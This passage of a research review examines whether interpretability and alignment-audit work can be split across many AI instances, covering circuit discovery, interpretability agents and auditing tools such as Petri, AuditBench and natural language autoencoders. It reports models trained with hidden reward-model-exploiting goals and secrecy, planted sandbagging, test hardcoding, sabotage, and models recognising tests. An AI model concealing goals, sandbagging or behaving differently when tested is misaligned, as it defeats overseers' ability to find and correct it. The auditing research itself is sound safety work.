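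| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that a name has appeared before | S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same thing by another route | S-inhibition heads |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about a name to the word after it | Induction heads |

The researchers searched by patching, which replaces a part's activation with the one it has on a different input. They used a similar sentence with three unrelated names, so it contained no clue about who gets the drink. First they patched each head and let the change reach the output only by the direct path, which identified the name movers. Then they patched the heads again and let the change reach only the name movers, which identified the S-inhibition heads. They continued in the same way back towards the input.

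Instances could test all 144 heads in a round at once, but the four rounds would still run one after another. This order is partly meant to save effort. With enough instances, all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small could be tested in a single round, but the results would still be hard to interpret in any other order. For example, learning that head 8.6 changes where head 9.9 attends isn't much use until somebody knows that head 9.9 copies names.

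The 26 heads keep 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" when every other head is switched off. But Wang and colleagues also found that removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the whole network very differently, so the circuit is incomplete. Finding a complete circuit is hard partly because redundant parts, such as the backup name movers, hide each other's effects.

### A loop that removes connections

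Soon afterwards, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. A person still chooses the behaviour, collects prompts that show it and decides what counts as a part. ACDC then treats the network as a graph, with parts as nodes and connections as edges, and removes the edges that the behaviour doesn't need:

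1. Start at the output, with every edge in place.
2. Take one edge leading into the current part. Replace what it carries with what it would carry on a prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the full network. If the increase is below a threshold, τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. After testing every edge into that part, move one part back towards the input and repeat.

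In symbols, ACDC removes an edge if

*D*(full network, graph without the edge) − *D*(full network, current graph) < τ

where *D* is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose *D* is 0.100 and τ is 0.010. If *D* would be 0.104 without the next edge, ACDC removes that edge, and the following test starts from 0.104. Each test therefore depends on the ones before it, and instances could not divide up the edges of one circuit without risking a different result. In one of the cases that Conmy and colleagues studied, the order of the tests did affect the result.

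ACDC worked well on some known circuits. In one of them, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the network's 32,000 edges for this task, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It did worse on the indirect-object circuit, where it tended to miss the negative name movers because they work against the right answer. People also still had to explain what the parts did.

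Newer methods avoid the long sequence of tests by estimating the effect of every patch at once. They multiply the change in each part's activation by the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in that activation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two such methods on the same models and tasks and got quite different circuits. The overlap between the two circuits for a task averaged only 0.23, where 0 means no parts in common and 1 means all the same parts. So the search is now fast and needs no agent, but the parts that instances would have to explain depend on the method chosen.

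Searches for the circuits behind different behaviours don't depend on each other's results, so they can run in parallel. A person may not even have to list the behaviours first. According to *Automating and Scaling Interpretability*, a 2024 method from Marks and colleagues found thousands of circuits made of SAE features, many for behaviours nobody had anticipated.

### One graph for each prompt

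An attribution graph covers a single prompt instead of a whole behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed these graphs at Anthropic and built them from features instead of heads. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. Each feature reads from one layer, but it can write to that layer and every later one. For layer 3, the approximation is

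output of the MLP block in layer 3 ≈ *W*₁₃*a*₁ + *W*₂₃*a*₂ + *W*₃₃*a*₃

where *a*₁ lists how active the features of layer 1 are, and *W*₁₃ holds what each of them writes to layer 3. The graph adds up a feature's effects through all the layers it writes to, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler.

To trace a prompt, the method replaces the MLP blocks with the active features and adds an error term wherever the features fall short, so that the output is exactly the same as before. It also holds fixed where each attention head looks. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

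edge = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose that on the prompt "The month after March is", the month feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes "April". The feature for "next in a sequence" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the same "April" feature. The two edges are 5 × 0.4 = 2 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the "April" feature receives 3.5, and slightly more than half of that comes from the month feature.

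In a real example, the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features for using that word's first letter to a feature for saying "DAG". The word "National" had almost no effect in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly influences the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and so can't explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover these patterns.

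The public software library *circuit-tracer* makes each of these graphs from a model, a trained set of transcoders and a prompt, without needing any other graph. Training the transcoders takes a lot of compute but is only done once, and after that each prompt is an independent task. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library for popular open models, and Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

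Reading the graphs takes more work, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes but loses 20% of the behaviour explained, and the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many features will also appear in more than one graph, so instances need a shared set of labels, or they may describe the same feature in different ways.

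A graph also explains only one prompt, so a graph for "March" doesn't establish that the model uses the same circuit for "October". Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the weights between features directly, because these apply to every prompt, but often found them harder to interpret than the graphs. The transcoder is also only an approximation. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model replaced all the MLP blocks, without error terms, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

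### Agents that explain published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six circuits that human researchers had already found and explained. These included the indirect-object circuit and a circuit of 64 heads in LLaMA-7B that keeps track of which object is in which box. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, examined each part of a circuit independently, so the parts could be analysed in parallel. For each part, it formed several hypotheses, wrote new prompts to test them and revised the hypotheses, taking 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls on average. Once every part had a description, Claude grouped the parts by function without running more experiments.

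GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. They often matched, though usually not for a whole circuit. The agent did about as well as a single reply from Claude based on a fixed set of experimental results. Parkhamchuk and Payne had found a similar result with feature labels.

The comparison with published answers was unreliable. Claude reproduced the indirect-object circuit's groups and head numbers from memory when asked about it without any experiments. It got all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads right but listed two wrong heads among the duplicate-token heads. When it analysed the circuit, it never mentioned recognising it. For the box circuit, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall the indirect-object circuit.

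To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled versions. Accuracy barely changed at first but fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix. Memory therefore can't account for everything the agent got right. It is unclear how much memory contributed, because the agent might also have detected the pattern despite moderate noise.

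Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Human researchers had described one head in another small model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They therefore proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts heads together exactly when they can be swapped. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groups for the indirect-object circuit averaged 0.03, which was better than random groups (−0.28) but well below the published human groups (0.21). The test checks how heads are grouped but not how they are described, so a correct group with a wrong description would still score well.

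The agent's tools may also have made the tasks look more independent than they are. The tools could measure a head's effect on the model's answer, but not its effect on other heads. The S-inhibition heads matter because they change where the name mover heads attend, and an agent studying only one of them, such as head 8.6, could only infer this.

### Circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the memory problem by using 84 circuits in small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. The programs specify what each of the 163 parts does. One program outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In its circuit, an MLP block marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks.

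The agent, HyVE, takes one part at a time. It observes the part's activity, proposes a role and tests the proposal by intervening on the part, with up to three attempts. After going through all the parts, it labels each part with one of five roles, describes the part in words and works out what the whole circuit is for. Two language models scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran |
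|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always answered "mapper" would get 44% (72 of the 163 parts). The description scores are a better guide, and even the best is only 0.59.

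The three stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and most of their failures came when they tried to test those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were more likely to miss part of the claim. Newer models will probably write code with fewer errors, but that won't help if the experiment tests the wrong thing.

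A correct account of the task is weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network and instead worked out the program from the example inputs and outputs.

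The researchers also tried HyVE on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right, and Gemini, which had the best description score on the small circuits, got only one. Gemini's descriptions often said that activity produced the answer when it merely accompanied it. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that good results on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

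Both studies show that agents can explain parts separately with some success if someone gives them the circuit. They provide less evidence about whether the separate explanations fit together. The 84 artificial circuits have fewer than two parts each on average, so most have hardly any connections to explain.

### How often circuits share parts

If circuits had no parts in common, each instance could analyse one circuit alone. But Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) observe in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model handled every task in a different way, having a circuit for each task would be no better than having the model itself. Shared parts reduce the total amount to explain but make the analyses depend on one another.

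Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a task called Colored Objects, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 heads in at least one of the circuits, 25 were in both. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the circuit for comparing years has almost nothing in common with the indirect-object circuit.

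Li and Subramani provide the broadest evidence, from five models and six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions. With one of their two search methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections of a tenth of the network's parts. Switching off another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as switching off its own. In the one model they examined closely, most of the shared parts were MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block but use different neurons inside it.

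When circuits were built from single neurons, the overlap between tasks almost disappeared, except between two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. But the circuits also became unstable. On average, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples of the same task, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. In one model, SAE features behaved much like neurons. Using smaller parts therefore makes the circuits for different tasks more separate, but there may then be no single circuit for "addition" to give to an AI instance.

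Other results vary with the tasks and the method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that any two of its tasks shared about half or more of their components in Gemma-3-12B, though some overlap is unsurprising because all the tasks involved judging text. In three Llama models, *Weight Patching* (2026) found that six instruction-following tasks had almost none of their most important heads and neurons in common. Overall, sharing seems common among heads and MLP blocks, but nobody can yet give a general rate.

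### One part, several descriptions

A head shared by two circuits may do a different job in each. In the indirect-object circuit, the induction heads signal where the repeated name first appeared. Researchers had originally identified such heads by another behaviour, predicting that a word will be followed by whatever followed it last time. Two instances that each studied one of these behaviours could both describe head 5.5 correctly and still disagree.

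Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are also active in the Colored Objects task, but there they suppress all the colours about equally and slightly hurt the model's performance. An instance studying only that task might have dismissed the heads as noise. The researchers could see what was going wrong because they knew the indirect-object circuit. When they adjusted four heads to make the Colored Objects circuit behave more like it, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

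In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested the effect of the task more directly. Their prompts list the connections between three points, A, B and C. The model is asked either whether there is a path from A through B to C or whether A connects directly to C. The facts and the heads under study stay the same. In one small model, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head and nearly eliminated its influence on another.

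In two larger models, the researchers edited an early activation so that the model read a different fact from the one named in the written instruction. The same heads then responded to the new fact. They also measured how a change in one head affects a later head, before and after the edit. In Gemma-2-9B, predictions based on the matching condition had 53.6% less error than predictions based on an average of the two. In Qwen3-14B, the improvement was only 5.0%. A single description of how these two heads interact would therefore be much less accurate than separate descriptions in Gemma, but only slightly less accurate in Qwen.

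Instances can analyse circuits in parallel, but each instance's account of a part that several circuits share may be true only for the task it studied. To address this, a team could first run the automatic search on many behaviours and list the parts that keep appearing. It could then give each of those parts to a single instance, together with every circuit that uses it, and leave the rest to instances working on one circuit each. Work on the shared parts would have to wait for the search to finish, but the search takes less effort than the analysis.

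## Can audits be divided by behaviour?

Circuit analysis starts from a known behaviour, but most of the work in an audit is finding the behaviour. Developers have still split audits among many instances, usually by giving each instance one suspicion or situation to test on the target model.

Most of these instances only converse with the target model, which researchers call black-box auditing. White-box auditing also uses the model's internals, such as its SAE features. Only white-box auditing is interpretability in the usual sense, so success with black-box auditing shows that audits can be divided, but not that interpretability can.

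### One scenario for each instance

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program for black-box audits. It turns an audit into a list of tasks:

1. Researchers write seed instructions, each describing a situation or behaviour to test. One might have the target model summarise documents for a company, with evidence of wrongdoing buried among them.
2. For each seed instruction, an auditor agent invents the details and holds a long conversation with the target model. The auditor plays the user, simulates any tools, and can go back and try a different message.
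3. A judge, which is another language model, scores the transcript on dimensions such as deception, sycophancy (putting agreement with the user above accuracy) and encouragement of delusions.
4. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The conversations can all run at once because no auditor needs another's transcript. Anthropic first ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The announcement, *Petri*, lists deception, subversion of oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse among the behaviours that came up. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seed instructions to 181 and used two auditor models and three judges, so each target model had 181 × 2 = 362 conversations and 362 × 3 = 1,086 scores. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

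The average scores are useful for comparing models but mean little by themselves, because they depend on what is on the list. If a model deceives the user in 5 of 100 conversations, its deception rate is 5%. Adding 100 conversations that give it no reason to deceive anyone would halve the rate, although the model would not have changed.

A worrying transcript also needs follow-up, which can't begin until the transcript exists. After several models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, Anthropic reran the scenario with one factor changed at a time. The models' behaviour depended heavily on how much freedom their instructions gave them and on whether the company's leaders were complicit. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. These results suggest that the models were partly acting out a familiar kind of story, whereas someone who read only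 the first transcripts might have concluded that they were trying to prevent harm.

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), an audit at Google DeepMind, included a second round of this kind. The audit first tested Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to sabotage the work, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. An experimental investigator agent then varied the scenarios to find out why. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour usually brought the rate close to zero. The sabotage in the first round's transcripts was real, but the second round showed that it usually depended on how the scenarios were set up.

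### Three auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested three ways of dividing an audit. The researchers had planted the behaviours themselves, so they knew what the audits should find.

| Agent | Task for each instance | Looks inside the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for one named behaviour | No | 88% of runs succeeded |
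| Red-teaming agent | Explore one starting idea | No | Found 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Investigator, alone | Find a hidden goal | Yes | Succeeded in 13% of runs |
| Investigators, pooled | Find the same hidden goal | Yes | Succeeded in 42% of runs |

For the first two agents, the researchers made ten target models by writing one quirk, such as excessive deference to the user, into each model's system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation begins). The evaluation agent read a description of the quirk and had to build a test that could tell the altered model from a normal one. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that it made five attempts per model. It failed mostly on a few behaviours that are subtle or hard to provoke, including self-promotion and research sandbagging (deliberately doing research badly).

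The red-teaming agent had no specific behaviour to look for. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes with the same title as Anthropic's post, reports that it tried 255 seed instructions twice each, and that a filter reduced the 510 conversations to the 60 most concerning, which a person then had to read. Boyer also notes that the agent sometimes found a quirk through the target model's system prompt, which wouldn't be possible if training had produced the quirk.

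The investigator's harder target was a version of Claude that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal, as described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model does whatever it believes a reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, will rate highly, even when the reward model is wrong. Three of four human teams had identified this goal. Each investigator could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its SAE features, and each run took three to eight hours. An investigator working alone succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis.

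Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%, more than three times the rate for a single investigator. This is the clearest evidence so far that combining separate investigations can reveal more than each finds alone.

The gain looks smaller next to what the separate reports should have contained. According to Boyer, the pooling agent started from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had a 13% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the ten was right would be

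1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The pooling agent succeeded in 42% of cases, although the answer should have been in its reports about 75% of the time. On average it would have had one or two correct reports and eight or nine wrong ones, with no indication of which were correct. The 75% is an estimate that assumes the ten reports came from runs like those that gave the 13%. But it suggests that much of what the parallel search found was lost when the results were combined.

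All of the investigator's figures come from one target model, which Anthropic also used to develop the investigator, so the investigator may do worse on other models. More attempts also don't help when the agents can hardly ever provoke a behaviour. Boyer reports that a conversation-only investigator failed to identify research sandbagging and hardcoding of test cases (writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem), even with 50 runs on each of the ten quirks.

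### Does looking inside help?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a much broader test. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 target models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained every model to keep its behaviour secret, using a weaker and a stronger method. Models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests before the secrecy training and in about 2% after the stronger method.

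An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each target model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 separate investigations. It could always hold ordinary conversations. The other tools included three black-box techniques:

- Prefilling writes the first words of the target model's reply and lets the model continue.
- User sampling has the target model write the user's next message instead of its own.
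- Text completion gives the target model plain text to continue, with no conversation around it.

Each technique also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the investigator.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
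| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The scaffolded tools did best because they made the agent try more things. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. Giving the agent a batch of varied results solved that problem, and the work of producing such a batch is easy to divide among instances.

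The five white-box tools did worse than the scaffolded ones. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents with weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with stronger secrecy training. SAEs gave little benefit overall. The worst tool was honesty steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations to make it more honest. It reduced the success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often falsely confessed to misconduct and the agent followed these leads.

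White-box tools did help in some cases. One target model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 when it could see that features for AI governance and regulation were active. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, but in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, which doesn't look inside the model.

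The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from inside the model. In a model that hardcoded test cases, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed directly at the behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so the results probably understate what a stronger investigator could do with the same tools.

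*Pando* (2026) suggests why the comparison so often favours talking to the model. If the target model's explanations are faithful, an auditor can just ask for them, and *Pando* found that black-box prompting then did at least as well as every white-box method. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based attribution helped, using the same measure of sensitivity as the faster circuit searches. Most other white-box methods did not help, and *Pando* concludes that access to the internals is useful only if the method isolates the features that matter to the decision.

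This seems to conflict with *AuditBench*, where white-box tools did worst on the most secretive models. But *AuditBench* did not include gradient-based attribution, so the two benchmarks largely tested different tools. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that mechanistic tools such as activation oracles have not yet clearly improved interpretability agents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that all such results can vary a lot with how researchers planted the behaviour and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

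### Behaviours that nobody listed

A thousand instances with different seed instructions will test only things that somebody thought of. According to a project proposal on Manifund, a funding website, Petri and similar tools make it easy to explore scenarios that people suggest but don't find new categories of problem. The low score for Petri's transcripts in *AuditBench* illustrates this. Most of Petri's standard seed instructions concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, whereas the planted behaviours included growing increasingly peppy during a conversation and defending the dignity of inanimate objects.

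One reply is to make the list longer and more varied. Anthropic says it spends most of its time on seed instructions brainstorming, and deliberately includes situations that aren't yet plausible. It also invites outsiders to contribute. Another reply is to give instances no list. *AuditBench*'s investigator isn't told which behaviour to look for, and it reliably found planted flattery and self-promotion through conversation alone. Chen, Wen and Kirchner combine the two approaches in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their AI researchers each work on one known failure, and open-ended Petri audits then look for problems the known tests would miss.

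Some evidence suggests that an open-ended audit can catch serious misbehaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human and an auditing agent together examined five models. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not wrongly accuse the other two. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

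A behaviour that depends on a rare combination of conditions is harder to find. If each conversation has a probability *p* of triggering the behaviour, the chance that at least one of *n* conversations triggers it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the behaviour needs three conditions at once, and each is present in one conversation in 20, independently of the others. Then *p* is 1 in 8,000. A list of 181 scenarios would have about a 2% chance of triggering the behaviour, and 8,000 scenarios would have a 63% chance, so running thousands of instances helps. But trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because 100 conditions give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. And if no auditor ever includes one of the required conditions, *p* is zero and more instances make no difference.

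In one of *AuditBench*'s behaviours, the target model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An investigator using ordinary conversation rarely discovered this, and none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the target model writes the user's messages, revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The target model often wrote as someone who said they worked at Anthropic, because it had learned the behaviour from examples of that kind. The investigator noticed this and compared how the model treated users from different companies. So auditors don't always have to think of the condition that triggers a behaviour themselves, provided that training has left a trace of it that they can draw out.

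Even under the right conditions, an audit may miss a behaviour if the target model recognises the test. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test fell by a median of 47.3%. But the changes also placed opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and among more ordinary material, where some target models overlooked them. Those conversations are hard to distinguish from ones in which the model noticed the opportunity and behaved well.

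### One goal behind many behaviours

The hidden goal that Marks and colleagues trained into a model is a good test of whether separate findings can be combined. They first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model puts chocolate in recipes, avoids recommending doctor visits, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions.

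Suppose a team gave each of these behaviours to a different instance. One would report that the model is fond of chocolate, another that it is dangerously reluctant to mention doctors. All 47 reports would be accurate, but none would explain that the model does these things because it is pursuing high scores from a reward model it believes to be flawed. Somebody could fix the behaviours one at a time and leave that goal in place. Marks and colleagues also found that the model pursued the goal through behaviours they had not trained, so even a complete list of the trained ones would not predict what the model does next.

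*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested which white-box tools help an auditing agent connect individual biases. SAEs found features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that links them. SAEs had helped in the 2025 experiments, but only when researchers trained them on the data that had given the target model its goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on general data.

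A new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes activations in sentences instead of as a sum of features. One copy of the target model turns an activation *h* into a short text, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for making ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, where *ĥ* is the recovered activation. This measure doesn't require the text to be true, but the texts became more informative during training.

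Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs found the hidden goal in 12–15% of runs without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply and read that the behaviour was an instance of "known reward model biases". The NLA helped agents see what a bias they had already found was an example of, but did not help them find many more biases.

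This is encouraging for dividing audits, since an instance studying one behaviour can sometimes find the cause it shares with the others. However, the test was favourable because the target model had read documents that named and explained its biases, so there was a description for the NLA to bring out. A goal that no document describes might be much harder to put into words. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later one named individual biases but not the goal behind them. NLAs sometimes invent details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

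In the same experiments, agents that could search all of the training data did worse than agents that could search only its first stage, pretraining, where the fictional study was. The agents with full access mainly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed that misalignment comes from there. Running more copies of such an agent would not help, because each copy would make the same assumption. A team would do better to assign the stages to different instances, so that every stage gets searched.

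### Overlap and a second round

*AuditBench* shows that instances with different starting points can complement one another. Investigators that read Petri's transcripts detected a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those without the transcripts. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Each group often missed a behaviour that the other usually found. Giving the same target model to both groups takes twice as much work but covers more behaviours.

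Pooling predictions from many runs makes the correct ones hard to pick out, because Sheshadri and colleagues allowed each run ten predictions and counted it as a success if any one was right. At a success rate of 35.5%, only about one prediction in 28 would describe the planted behaviour if each successful run had one correct prediction. Counting how often a prediction recurs would help, but agents can repeat the same mistake. Several judged the model that grew steadily more enthusiastic to be merely sycophantic, even though Petri's summaries described the change.

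A second round could test the most promising predictions, as the pooling agent and *Gram*'s investigator did in different ways. But the pooled findings could narrow the search. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as those that had not, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. So a team could have some second-round instances start afresh without seeing the pooled findings, while the rest follow up the leads.

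## Are neurons or learned features the right units to hand out?

Someone has to choose the units before a thousand instances can each take one. Neurons are part of the network, while learned features come from a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), that researchers train to describe the first. If a feature exists only because of how researchers trained the second network, a correct label for it describes their method rather than the model, and this is true however many such features the instances label.

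A sensible label can't rule this out. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time led them to find brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions.

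The evidence that a unit belongs to the model is stronger if researchers find it again when they repeat their method, and if changing it changes what the model does. Researchers always find the same neurons, because the network's design fixes them. Many moved to features anyway, because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2026 Cammarata argued that they had misread the evidence, and researchers have debated that claim since.

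### The case against neurons

*DUNE* (2026) gives typical examples of polysemantic neurons from a very small version of Google's Gemma 3. Neuron 139 in layer 16 responds both to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, and its automatic label scored only 0.64. Neuron 543 responds to mathematical notation and to everyday prose, but its label scored 0.93, so even a high label score doesn't prove that a neuron has one meaning. DUNE splits neurons into subunits with more specific patterns. It split neuron 139 into 24, which would turn one labelling task into 24.

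Superposition is the usual explanation for neurons that respond to several things, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes it from polysemanticity. Researchers observe polysemanticity when they look at what activates a neuron, while superposition is a hypothesis about how the network stores concepts. A neuron could respond to several things for other reasons.

If superposition is common, neurons are poor units because there are far too few of them. With one meaning for each neuron, *n* neurons can represent *n* concepts. With overlapping directions, according to *what are polysemantic neurons*, they can represent roughly

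*e*^(*Cn*)

concepts, where *C* depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate. If *C* were 0.1, for example, 100 neurons could represent about 22,000 concepts and 200 neurons about 485 million. A complete set of neuron labels would then leave out nearly everything the network knows.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that single neurons seem not to represent specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, they picked the best detector among a model's neurons and the best among the features of a transcoder, which learns to reproduce the output of an MLP block. They then checked the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. The transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model itself represents such phrases separately.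 The transcoder may have features for them only because they are common in text.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found similar evidence in AlexNet, an early image model. It compared the model's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand.

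### The case against learned features

One problem with learned features is that their number depends on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have a single month feature, while a larger one might have a feature for each month. Researchers call this splitting. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the choice between them determines whether a team has one task or twelve.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has a month feature and a separate feature for "March". The SAE is trained to use few features at a time, so instead of representing the word "March" with both features, it can build the month direction into the "March" feature and leave the month feature inactive. The month feature then responds to every month except March. The instance studying it would find this exception but couldn't explain it, because the explanation is in a feature assigned to another instance.

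How common these two faults are depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw neither in their own transcoders by default, but could induce both by changing the training. They found very little splitting in a public dictionary of 262,000 features, where a neuron with any matching features typically had two, one for its positive and one for its negative activations, and occasionally a duplicate.

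The instability of dictionaries is a more serious problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. The two in each pair differed only in their random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from. A feature counted as recurring if the other transcoder had one that read from and wrote to nearly the same directions. (The cosine similarity had to be above 0.7 for both, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.)

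| Features in the dictionary | Features that recurred | Share of the dictionary |
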